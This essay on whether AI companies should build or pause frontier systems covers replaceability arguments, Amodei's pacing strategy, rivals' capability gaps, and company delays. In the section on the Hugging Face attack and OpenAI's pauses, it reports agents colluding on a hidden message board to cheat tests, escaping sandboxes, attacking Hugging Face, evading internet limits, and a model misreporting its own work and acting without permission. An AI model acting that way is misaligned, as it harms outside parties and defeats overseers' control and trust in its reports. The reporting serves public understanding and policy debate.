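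AI companies can go further than Blair did and claim that taking part makes the world safer. If a dangerous system is coming regardless, it is better for its makers to test it thoroughly, guard it from thieves and hold it back when something looks wrong. A careful company that stays out leaves the work to others and loses its influence over rivals and lawmakers. It also gives up safety research on the most advanced models, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. If all that is true, a company that refuses to build avoids doing wrong itself but leaves everyone else in more danger.

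The argument rests on three premises. The first is that others would succeed without the careful company; otherwise, the company is creating the danger itself. The second is that those others would be less careful; otherwise, the company has no safety reason to get there before them. The third is that the company's participation does not speed up the whole field; otherwise, everyone has less time to learn how to control what they are building.

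### How much speed cancels out the care?

A company that speeds up the field a little may still do more good than harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that if a careful company stays out, a careless rival will build a very powerful system in five years, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the careful company built the system on the same date instead, the chance would be 12%. But its entry attracts investors and makes its rival hurry, so the system arrives early, and each lost year of safety research adds 4 percentage points to the risk. Entering therefore lowers the risk if the careful company builds the system first and it arrives less than two years early.

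If the careful company brings the date forward by *y* years, the risk is 12 + 4*y* percent. This equals the rival's 20% when *y* is 2, so the risk added by the earlier date cancels out the reduction from extra care.

So far the rival was certain to succeed. If there is only a probability *q* that anyone else would build the system, the risk from staying out is 20% times *q*. Taking part lowers the risk only if *q* is greater than (12 + 4*y*)/20:

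| Years by which the company brings the date forward | Risk if it takes part | How likely someone else must be to build the system for the risks to be equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 16% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 24% | No probability is high enough |

A company that speeds things up by a year therefore needs to be more than 80% sure that someone else would succeed. It has to make this estimate itself, and it profits if the estimate is high enough to justify going ahead.

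The table also favours the company's case by assuming that its system replaces its rival's. If the rival builds one anyway, there are two dangerous systems. If the dates don't change and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.88 × 0.80), or about 30%, up from 20% with the rival's system alone. To get the total back to 20%, the careful company would also have to cut its rival's risk from 20% to about 9%, perhaps by sharing safety methods, winning stricter laws or building defences.

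### Glover and the chemical weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons, thinking it would be better if nobody did this research but saying, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover notes that a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could often say the same. Most people would not take the excuse seriously from them, but it is hard to refute for anyone who, like Glover, judges actions by their consequences.

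He answers that the scientist has usually left out most of the consequences. Someone who refuses the job can look for more useful research, which the other candidates might not have bothered to do. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and secretly working slowly has drawbacks too, because a person who lies all day at work may find it hard to be honest elsewhere.

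These side effects don't always settle the matter. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family, little money and almost no chance of other work, and accepts that this person might be right to take the job. He contrasts ordinary people with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose example could influence many others. The head of a leading AI company is much closer to Russell's position. If such a company stopped work because of the danger, investors, governments and its rivals' staff would notice.

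Such a decision could also start what Glover calls a spiral, in which each person's choice affects how many others make the same one. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence falls and more people sell. In AI, a new company with billions of dollars can persuade its rivals that they need to raise more money and move faster. This then puts pressure on the new company, so each of them can honestly say it is responding to the others.

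A company might reply that its contribution to the race is too small to notice. In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can detect the loss of one bean, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch. Similarly, if ten companies together use up two years in which researchers could have made AI safer, none can count its share as zero.

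### Do we need more than consequences?

Glover thought the excuse sometimes works. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for philosophy students, summarises his view as that an action isn't wrong if it really makes no difference. Many people find this too lenient, and several have looked for something wrong with the scientist's choice that doesn't depend on its results.

One reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The philosopher David Lyons argued that this question adds nothing once we describe the action fully. In the scientist's case, the full description is "making weapons when someone equally qualified would otherwise make them". If everyone in that position took the job, the outcome would be the same as if they had all refused and their replacements had accepted. Glover agreed, and warned that ignoring what others will actually do can be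 disastrous, for instance if one country disarms alone.

This reply is weaker for AI companies than for voters or job applicants. There are only a few leading developers, and their chief executives can talk to one another, although antitrust law limits what they may agree to. They could therefore propose to their rivals or to a government that all of them stop. A company that has never tried to get its rivals to stop has not shown that it has no choice but to continue.

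Another possible objection is that going ahead is unfair. Glover thought it was unfair to stop helping to push a car uphill, because the others then have to push harder, but not unfair to skip voting in an election that your side will win anyway. The Pomona notes reply that someone who cares about fairness may think it wrong to leave the work to others even if this doesn't add to their burden. The dispute matters less for AI, because a company that races ahead makes it harder for the others to be careful.

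Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, thought that consequentialists leave out a person's integrity. In one of his examples, soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners tell a traveller called Jim that they will free nineteen if he kills one himself. In another, George is offered a job in a chemical weapons factory and learns that, if he refuses, it will go to someone who would do it more enthusiastically. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse because he was deeply opposed to such weapons. He thought Jim should probably shoot, but he did not think this was obvious.

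Glover accepted that we may admire people who refuse to take part in evil, whatever the consequences. He still thought that someone who let nineteen people die to protect his own integrity would be too concerned with himself. We can admire people's character without thinking they made the right decision. This seems correct, and it means that a researcher who would feel complicit in building dangerous AI has good reason to look hard at the consequences, but the feeling doesn't prove that building it is wrong.

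People make some allowance for those who are easy to replace. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) studied this using a model that predicts more blame or credit for people who would have been harder to replace. People seem most tempted by the excuse that someone else would do it anyway when the rules are unclear. In an experiment described in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), people did not use it to justify a selfish action that a social norm already condemned, but without such a norm they were more willing to act selfishly if somebody else might do so anyway. Frontier AI has no binding limit on risk and few settled customs, so developers should be especially suspicious of the excuse when they find it convincing.

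### Added risk and total risk

The added risk of a decision is the risk if a company goes ahead minus the risk if it doesn't. The total risk is the danger from everything the company is taking part in. When the careful company in the example replaces its rival without changing the date, its added risk is minus 8 percentage points, because the danger falls from 20% to 12%. It has also built something with about a one-in-eight chance of causing a catastrophe. A company that mentions only the reduction is hiding most of what the public would want to know.

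There is a good case for deciding whether to take part by how much risk doing so would add. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) measures the difference people make in a job by comparing them with whoever would have done it instead. In its example, Sophie takes a job at a petrochemical company so that she can give most of her salary to charity. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, so if she causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, nobody is worse off and the people her donations help are better off.

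This reasoning is harder to accept when a person's decision to do the work changes who is harmed. MacAskill gives the example of a financial trader who speculates on different crops from the ones her replacement would have chosen, and so harms different people. He thinks such work can still be justified if she doesn't intend the harm and either does less of it than her replacement or does far more good. With AI, some harms would fall on different people depending on which company built the system, and others would not. A global catastrophe would threaten much the same people whichever company caused it, so a real reduction in that risk benefits all of them. But a fraud made possible by one company's model might harm people whom a rival's model would never have harmed.

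MacAskill also discusses Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately made the factories less efficient than another manager would have. George's lack of enthusiasm would similarly have slowed the weapons research. Both men do the harmful work worse than a replacement would, whereas a company that builds the world's most capable AI does the dangerous part of the work better than its replacement. The company can still argue that its safeguards make up for this, but Schindler's example does little to support its case.

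Added risk is also a poor basis for deciding who is responsible. Suppose two companies are equally able to build a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each would build it if the other stopped. Each company's added risk is then zero. If companies were responsible only for the risk they add, neither would be responsible for any of the 20% risk imposed on everyone.

A company can therefore use "someone else would build it" only as a reason for choosing the less bad of two options. The total risk may still be far higher than the public should have to accept, and the company ought to say so. It should also be willing to stop if its rivals do, because its excuse would no longer apply. A company that opposed an enforceable agreement to stop would show that its rivals were never its main reason for going ahead.

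### Amodei's "race to the top"

Dario Amodei has made the fullest recent case for taking part. In September 2026, he wrote that rushing would be reckless, but that refusing to build AI at all would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. In November, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

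Amodei calls the method a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that careful practices are possible and to make its rivals want to copy them. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done so. This is the right kind of answer to the problem of the second dangerous system, because Anthropic has to make its rivals safer as well as itself.

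Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. A company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. The sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for the sake of caution, but they don't show how fast or how dangerous the field would have been without it.

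Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that by racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, Anthropic leads others to race as well. He also thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate, so spreading them does not justify speeding up AI. Amodei accepts that a company can improve its rivals' practices without being in the lead, though less powerfully. He therefore needs to show that being first gives Anthropic enough extra influence to outweigh the extra speed, which is much harder than showing that it has some influence.

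Amodei thinks a pause in AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it is possible to build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The worry about authoritarian states is partly separate from the worry about careless rivals. A dictatorship might build a well-controlled system and use it to oppress people, so building AI before it does would not necessarily reduce the risk of an accident.

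Amodei does want to slow down, which he calls "pacing". He wrote in September that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. Since then, AI has begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents have hacked Hugging Face. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. He also wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

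His estimate of how much an extra year or two would reduce the risk makes the tension in his strategy more serious. If the reduction could be large, any company that brought the date forward by that much did a lot of damage, however careful it was with its own models.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) rejects the idea that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does. He argues that technology tends to follow money and that regulation can change where the money is. He also points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. According to Karpf, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. Their praise commits them to very little, but it is some reason to doubt that the other American companies would keep racing regardless of what Anthropic did.

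### The AI Futures Project's reply

Lifland (2026) responded to Amodei's November essay for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he calls the essay a step in the right direction but disagrees about how much time safety will take. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would need many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. The United States is nowhere near that many years ahead of China, so he thinks it probably needs an agreement with China.

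He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, he would start again, but go as slowly as possible without losing to China. So he also accepts that a rival's determination can justify going ahead, but he would test that determination first. Amodei, by contrast, treats the danger of authoritarian states building superintelligence first as a reason not to pause at all.

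Lifland also estimated how much time Amodei's proposals would gain. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. The estimates are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
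|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would gain only two or three days, according to the same forecasting model, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Even the longer waiting period falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. He would let a government agency extend it substantially, and other measures could add to it, but by these estimates most of the slowdown has yet to be achieved.

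The weak point in Lifland's plan is China's response, which nobody can know beforehand. China might take a pause as an invitation to talk or as a chance to catch up. If it chose to catch up, the United States would lose part of its lead and might then have less time to be careful. This risk has to be weighed against Lifland's estimate of how long safety will take. If that estimate is right, no plausible American lead would be long enough.

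### How far apart are the leading developers?

The claim that others would succeed is strongest within the United States. In October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI were reported to share first place on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166 points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found that an 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models corresponded to about four months. At that rate, Anthropic was about four months ahead of Google's October model. If one of these companies had closed, the others would probably have reached the same level within months.

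China is further behind, though estimates differ. According to Epoch AI, its best models have trailed America's by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), an American government testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the gap as almost closed, but models with similar overall scores can still differ in the most dangerous skills. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on British and American government testing in July, found the Chinese model significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models.

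When a company's rivals are only a few months behind, they would probably succeed even if it stopped, which gives it a better excuse for building. But a small lead also limits how much good the company can do by being careful. If it is four months ahead, it can spend at most four months on extra safety work before it loses its lead.

A follower's position also doesn't show how well it would do without a leader. Anthropic says China has stayed close partly by evading export controls on chips and partly through distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. It thinks stopping both could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Anthropic is right, some of the rivals it fears are progressing because American companies keep releasing better models for them to copy. One way to test this is to see whether Chinese progress slows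 when American companies keep their best models private. China also has much less computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to China since 2022, and 72% to the United States. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, so the failure of any one would change little.

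Evidence that rivals are less careful should come more from what they do than from their written policies. Outsiders can compare how well companies' safeguards hold up under attack, how they protect their models from theft, and whether they delay a release after a bad test. OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical, somewhat to its own disadvantage, which makes it harder for Anthropic to assume that the company most likely to take its place would be reckless.

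A company's effect on how fast everyone else moves is the hardest part to estimate. The leader's distance from the next developer gives a rough minimum, because if the leader disappeared, the frontier would fall back at least to that developer's level. In the invented example, a four-month speedup would add only 1.3 percentage points of risk, while the company's care removes 8. But the real effect could be much larger, since it includes the investment the company attracted to the field and every release that a rival hurried out in response. Some of the evidence is in the companies' own records of why they moved release dates or increased spending, which embedded evaluators could ask to see.

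## When may a company hold back on its own judgement?

A company that delays or withholds an AI model starts with less to justify than one that releases it. The delay exposes nobody to a new danger, and the company can usually end it at any time. Nobody outside the company has a claim to the model, just as drivers in 1970 had no claim to a car that Ford chose not to build. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training runs, dropped or postponed releases and kept discoveries secret, although no law required it.

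Holding back can still hurt people. Even if a company later restarts a delayed project, patients may have died waiting for a drug that the model would have helped to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring the public benefits worth $50 million a week, and that the company fears a disaster costing $100 billion. A six-week delay costs $300 million, so on expected value it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points, say from 5 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A delay fails this test if the company neither learns nor repairs anything during it. The presumption is also much weaker when people already depend on a model. For example, a hospital that has built its work around one may be in danger if the company suddenly switches it off.

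A company that restricts a powerful tool also chooses who gets it. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model off general sale because it was so good at finding software flaws, and gave selected technology companies and maintainers of important software access to repair their systems. That was a sensible use of the model, but it left a private company deciding whose software got repaired first. The company also usually keeps access to the model itself. If its researchers use a withheld model to build the next one, the public loses the benefits while the company extends its lead, and any danger that arises inside the company remains. So it matters whether a company has stopped releasing a model, stopped using it, or stopped training it.

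A company that holds back may also lose impatient customers to a less careful developer. But in the blocking version of the unilateralist's curse, a single veto stops a project, whereas here other companies can carry on. This reduces both the harm from a mistaken delay and the benefit of a justified one.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down and gave two reasons, one of which was an attack by its own AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 8 to 20 July, according to *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026). *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) ranks it among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI.

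OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on hacking exercises, some of which had no legitimate solution. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May in a store of software packages on OpenAI's computers. In July about 1,200 agents found this makeshift message board, and hundreds used it to discuss how to cheat. Agents broke out of the test environment, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the website *The Hugging Face Incident*. In at least twenty transcripts, an agent raised the question of whether to join the attack or other cheating. In three transcripts an agent mentioned warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried.

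According to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, OpenAI took about a week to notice. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, admitted that the company already had monitoring tools that could have caught the agents, but had not used them on this test because it had underestimated the system. Keeping the model off the market would not have prevented the harm, which came from a test.

OpenAI froze some research projects and restarted them one at a time under tighter controls. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Some of that work had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Another Chinese report, 刘's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), describes a monitoring system the company was building in the meantime, meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would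 need about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Its willingness to use that much computing power suggests that it wanted more than good publicity.

Sceptics quoted by 刘 still wondered whether "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders could not tell a real safety pause from a failed run. OpenAI also had business reasons to go slowly in some areas. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A pause can be justified whatever the motive, but a company that wants credit for one should name the problem it intends to fix and let an outsider check that it has been fixed.

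### OpenAI's second pause and its cancelled release

The repairs soon failed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported on 26 September that agents had again escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend. An agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. This went much further than a product delay usually does, because it covered the company's own use of the models.

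OpenAI restarted on 1 October, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, so the halt lasted ten days at most. The public heard about the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, when Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had tightened security and barred internet access during training. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The September pause therefore led to a definite improvement, though the new findings raise the question of whether OpenAI restarted too soon.

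On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI turned to improving later models and had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so users waited only a matter of weeks longer for a new model.

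OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout was probably easy to defend. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed it, but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. His concern is about future decisions, when the model might be more profitable and the fault harder to see.

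### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run is a harder case because, according to Amodei, it was not a response to any incident or to a credible concern that one had happened. The company had decided that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and promised to wait longer if it was still dissatisfied.

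The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but a company that expects thieves or its own agents to probe its defences has good reason to do this work before training a stronger model.

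Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, after it had begun. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company might have finished a round of pre-training and be using its computers for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose such a public deception. METR's staff inside Anthropic are better placed than either commenter to settle the question, if the company lets them publish the answer.

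*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead. The real loss was probably smaller, since OpenAI had also stopped work twice that summer and autumn. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, though other news may have helped.

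Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This addresses the advantage a company gets from using a model it hasn't released. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, and the wait gives people time to study a new model before it speeds up the development of its successor. Safety research can continue during the 14 days.

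Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was scornful of the promise. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 85 would have been nearer the truth. He imagined six more generations of Claude before AI became dangerously capable, so the waits would total 12 weeks. His criticism is fair if the wait is meant to give researchers enough time to solve alignment. But Amodei presented it as an experiment and a small first step, and two weeks is long enough to find some problems that would otherwise spread to the next model.

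### Withholding a discovery

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details of mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said that they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods, and they restricted access to the findings inside their companies. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies now plan to adopt those standards themselves in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

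The attack on encryption that Anthropic disclosed on 30 November seems to have been a separate matter. It concerned newer standards, and cryptographers could discuss it openly.

The usual presumption in favour of holding back applies differently to a weakness in encryption. An unreleased model harms nobody outside the company, but the weakness exists whether or not anyone publishes it. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and might not tell anyone. Publishing the method would help attackers at once, while silence would leave everyone else using encryption that can be broken. Announcing the danger without the details was a reasonable compromise, because it gave the owners of important networks a reason to change their encryption. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up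 this change.

Telling the American government first is more debatable. The NSA protects American communications, but it also spies on foreign ones, and a secret weakness could help it do so. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the United States and confirmed that it was real. Countries with weaker ties to the United States may have to wait. Companies in this position ought to brief the people who maintain the affected software, wherever they live, and set a date for telling the public more.

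The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team. The companies' statement did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supported careful disclosure but not slower research, arguing that discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies. This favours a short period of secrecy, used for extensive repair work.

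### Refusing a government customer

Refusing a customer raises a different problem from delaying a model, because the model already exists and the company sells it to others. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disputed how the military could use Claude. The department, which had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

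On 27 February, about an hour before the department's deadline for Anthropic to give way, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. After the deadline passed, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally keep for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

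Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under another statute, while it considered the case. These interim rulings left Anthropic shut out of Defense Department contracts but free to work with other agencies. Some contact with the department has continued, since the NSA, which is part of it, approached Anthropic about its cryptography research.

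The department's position has a serious democratic argument behind it. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws on surveillance and war, and officers answer to both, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier can forbid lawful uses of its product, it decides part of the country's defence policy through a private contract, and another supplier with worse values could do the same. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work in an emergency. A company that could switch off its model halfway through an operation because it disapproved would have too much power over soldiers' lives.

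But a supplier that declines to sell isn't commanding the army, because the government can still pass laws, build its own models or buy from another company, as it did that same evening. A contract requires both sides to agree, and a company may reasonably refuse to vouch for its product in a use where it expects the product to fail. Limiting use to what is lawful also gives less protection than it seems to when the law is old. American agencies can legally buy a great deal of commercial data about people's movements and habits, and AI could assemble it into a detailed record of almost anyone's life. The legislators who allowed these purchases may never have considered that possibility.

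The supplier has the better argument as long as it states its conditions before the sale and keeps to them afterwards. The government may respond by buying from another supplier. Branding the company a security risk goes much further, because it punishes a refusal the company was entitled to make and discourages other suppliers from refusing. Anthropic's claim would be weaker if the company were the only possible supplier of something essential, since its refusal would then amount to a veto. Even then, the right way to overrule it would be through a statute that legislators had debated in public, rather than a demand from one department.

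### Are companies already free to slow down?

David Sacks, the president's adviser, thinks AI companies have been asking for permission they don't need. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, writing that the easiest way for them to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and of seeking a system of government approval that would replace product liability. He thinks market pressure and the threat of lawsuits already discipline them. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* describes an interview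 in which he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

Sacks is right that a single company is free to hold back on its own judgement. Each of the 2026 delays went ahead without a new law or anyone's consent. Shareholders would struggle to challenge a delay in court, because American judges rarely second-guess directors' business decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Investors can still put pressure on a cautious company. OpenAI's August pause came as some of its shareholders were complaining about slow growth and an operating loss that had risen to $12.3 billion in a quarter, according to 刘.

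The companies answer that their own restraint binds nobody else. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote, according to VandeHei and Allen. On the same day, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would require developers to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

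Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, but his company, Anthropic, has adopted a wait of 14 days. The difference, at least 46 days, is roughly how much longer Anthropic thinks it can't wait unless other companies do too. This is a good reason to want a law, but it doesn't excuse a company from taking the precautions it can manage now.

On liability, Sacks and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses, Amodei writes that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every rule. But he doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Europe will soon test how much liability can do. From 9 December, its new rules will treat standalone software as a product, so injured people won't have to prove that the maker was careless. Even these rules can't make a company pay in full for a catastrophe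 that costs more than it owns.

### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

Sacks's advice to "agree" not to build superintelligence raises an antitrust problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides alone to postpone a model has made no agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply. It may announce its decision, and a rival may independently make the same one. If the two promise each other to wait, they have made an agreement, and courts are deeply suspicious of agreements between competitors to hold back products.

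A safety motive is a poor defence for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code puts public safety first. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price when seeking work, and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The justices wrote that an exception to the Sherman Act for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". AI companies would be making much the same argument if they defended a pact by saying that competition makes AI unsafe.

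This strictness guards against agreements that protect companies while making the public less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. They settled without admitting it. Leading AI companies could likewise use a joint slowdown to keep their positions and raise prices, which is what Sacks suspects.

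Other kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk. Companies can lobby together for a law and share ways of preventing accidents. They can probably also agree on common safety tests, because judges would weigh the benefits of such standards against any harm to competition. They can ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object, but its answer doesn't prevent private lawsuits, such as the one already accusing four developers of coordinating a slowdown. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can also sponsor voluntary agreements and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. It used this power during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

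Antitrust law is no excuse for a company that could slow down by itself, but it is a real obstacle to an agreement among rivals to limit the pace of AI. A vague assurance from officials that they won't object wouldn't remove that obstacle. An exemption should cover specific safety measures for a fixed period, under public supervision, and exclude prices, customers and anything that would keep new companies out of the market.

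### Two pauses that scientists called themselves

Biologists have twice persuaded an entire field to stop dangerous work before any law required it.

| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 bird flu |
|---|---|---|
| Who called the pause | Eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, in July 1974 | 39 flu researchers, in January 2012 |
| What they stopped | Certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics | Experiments that might help the virus spread more easily between mammals |
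| Planned length | Until an international meeting | 60 days |
| Actual length | About seven months | About a year |
| How it ended | The meeting agreed on precautions for each level of risk | The researchers declared it over in countries that had settled their rules |

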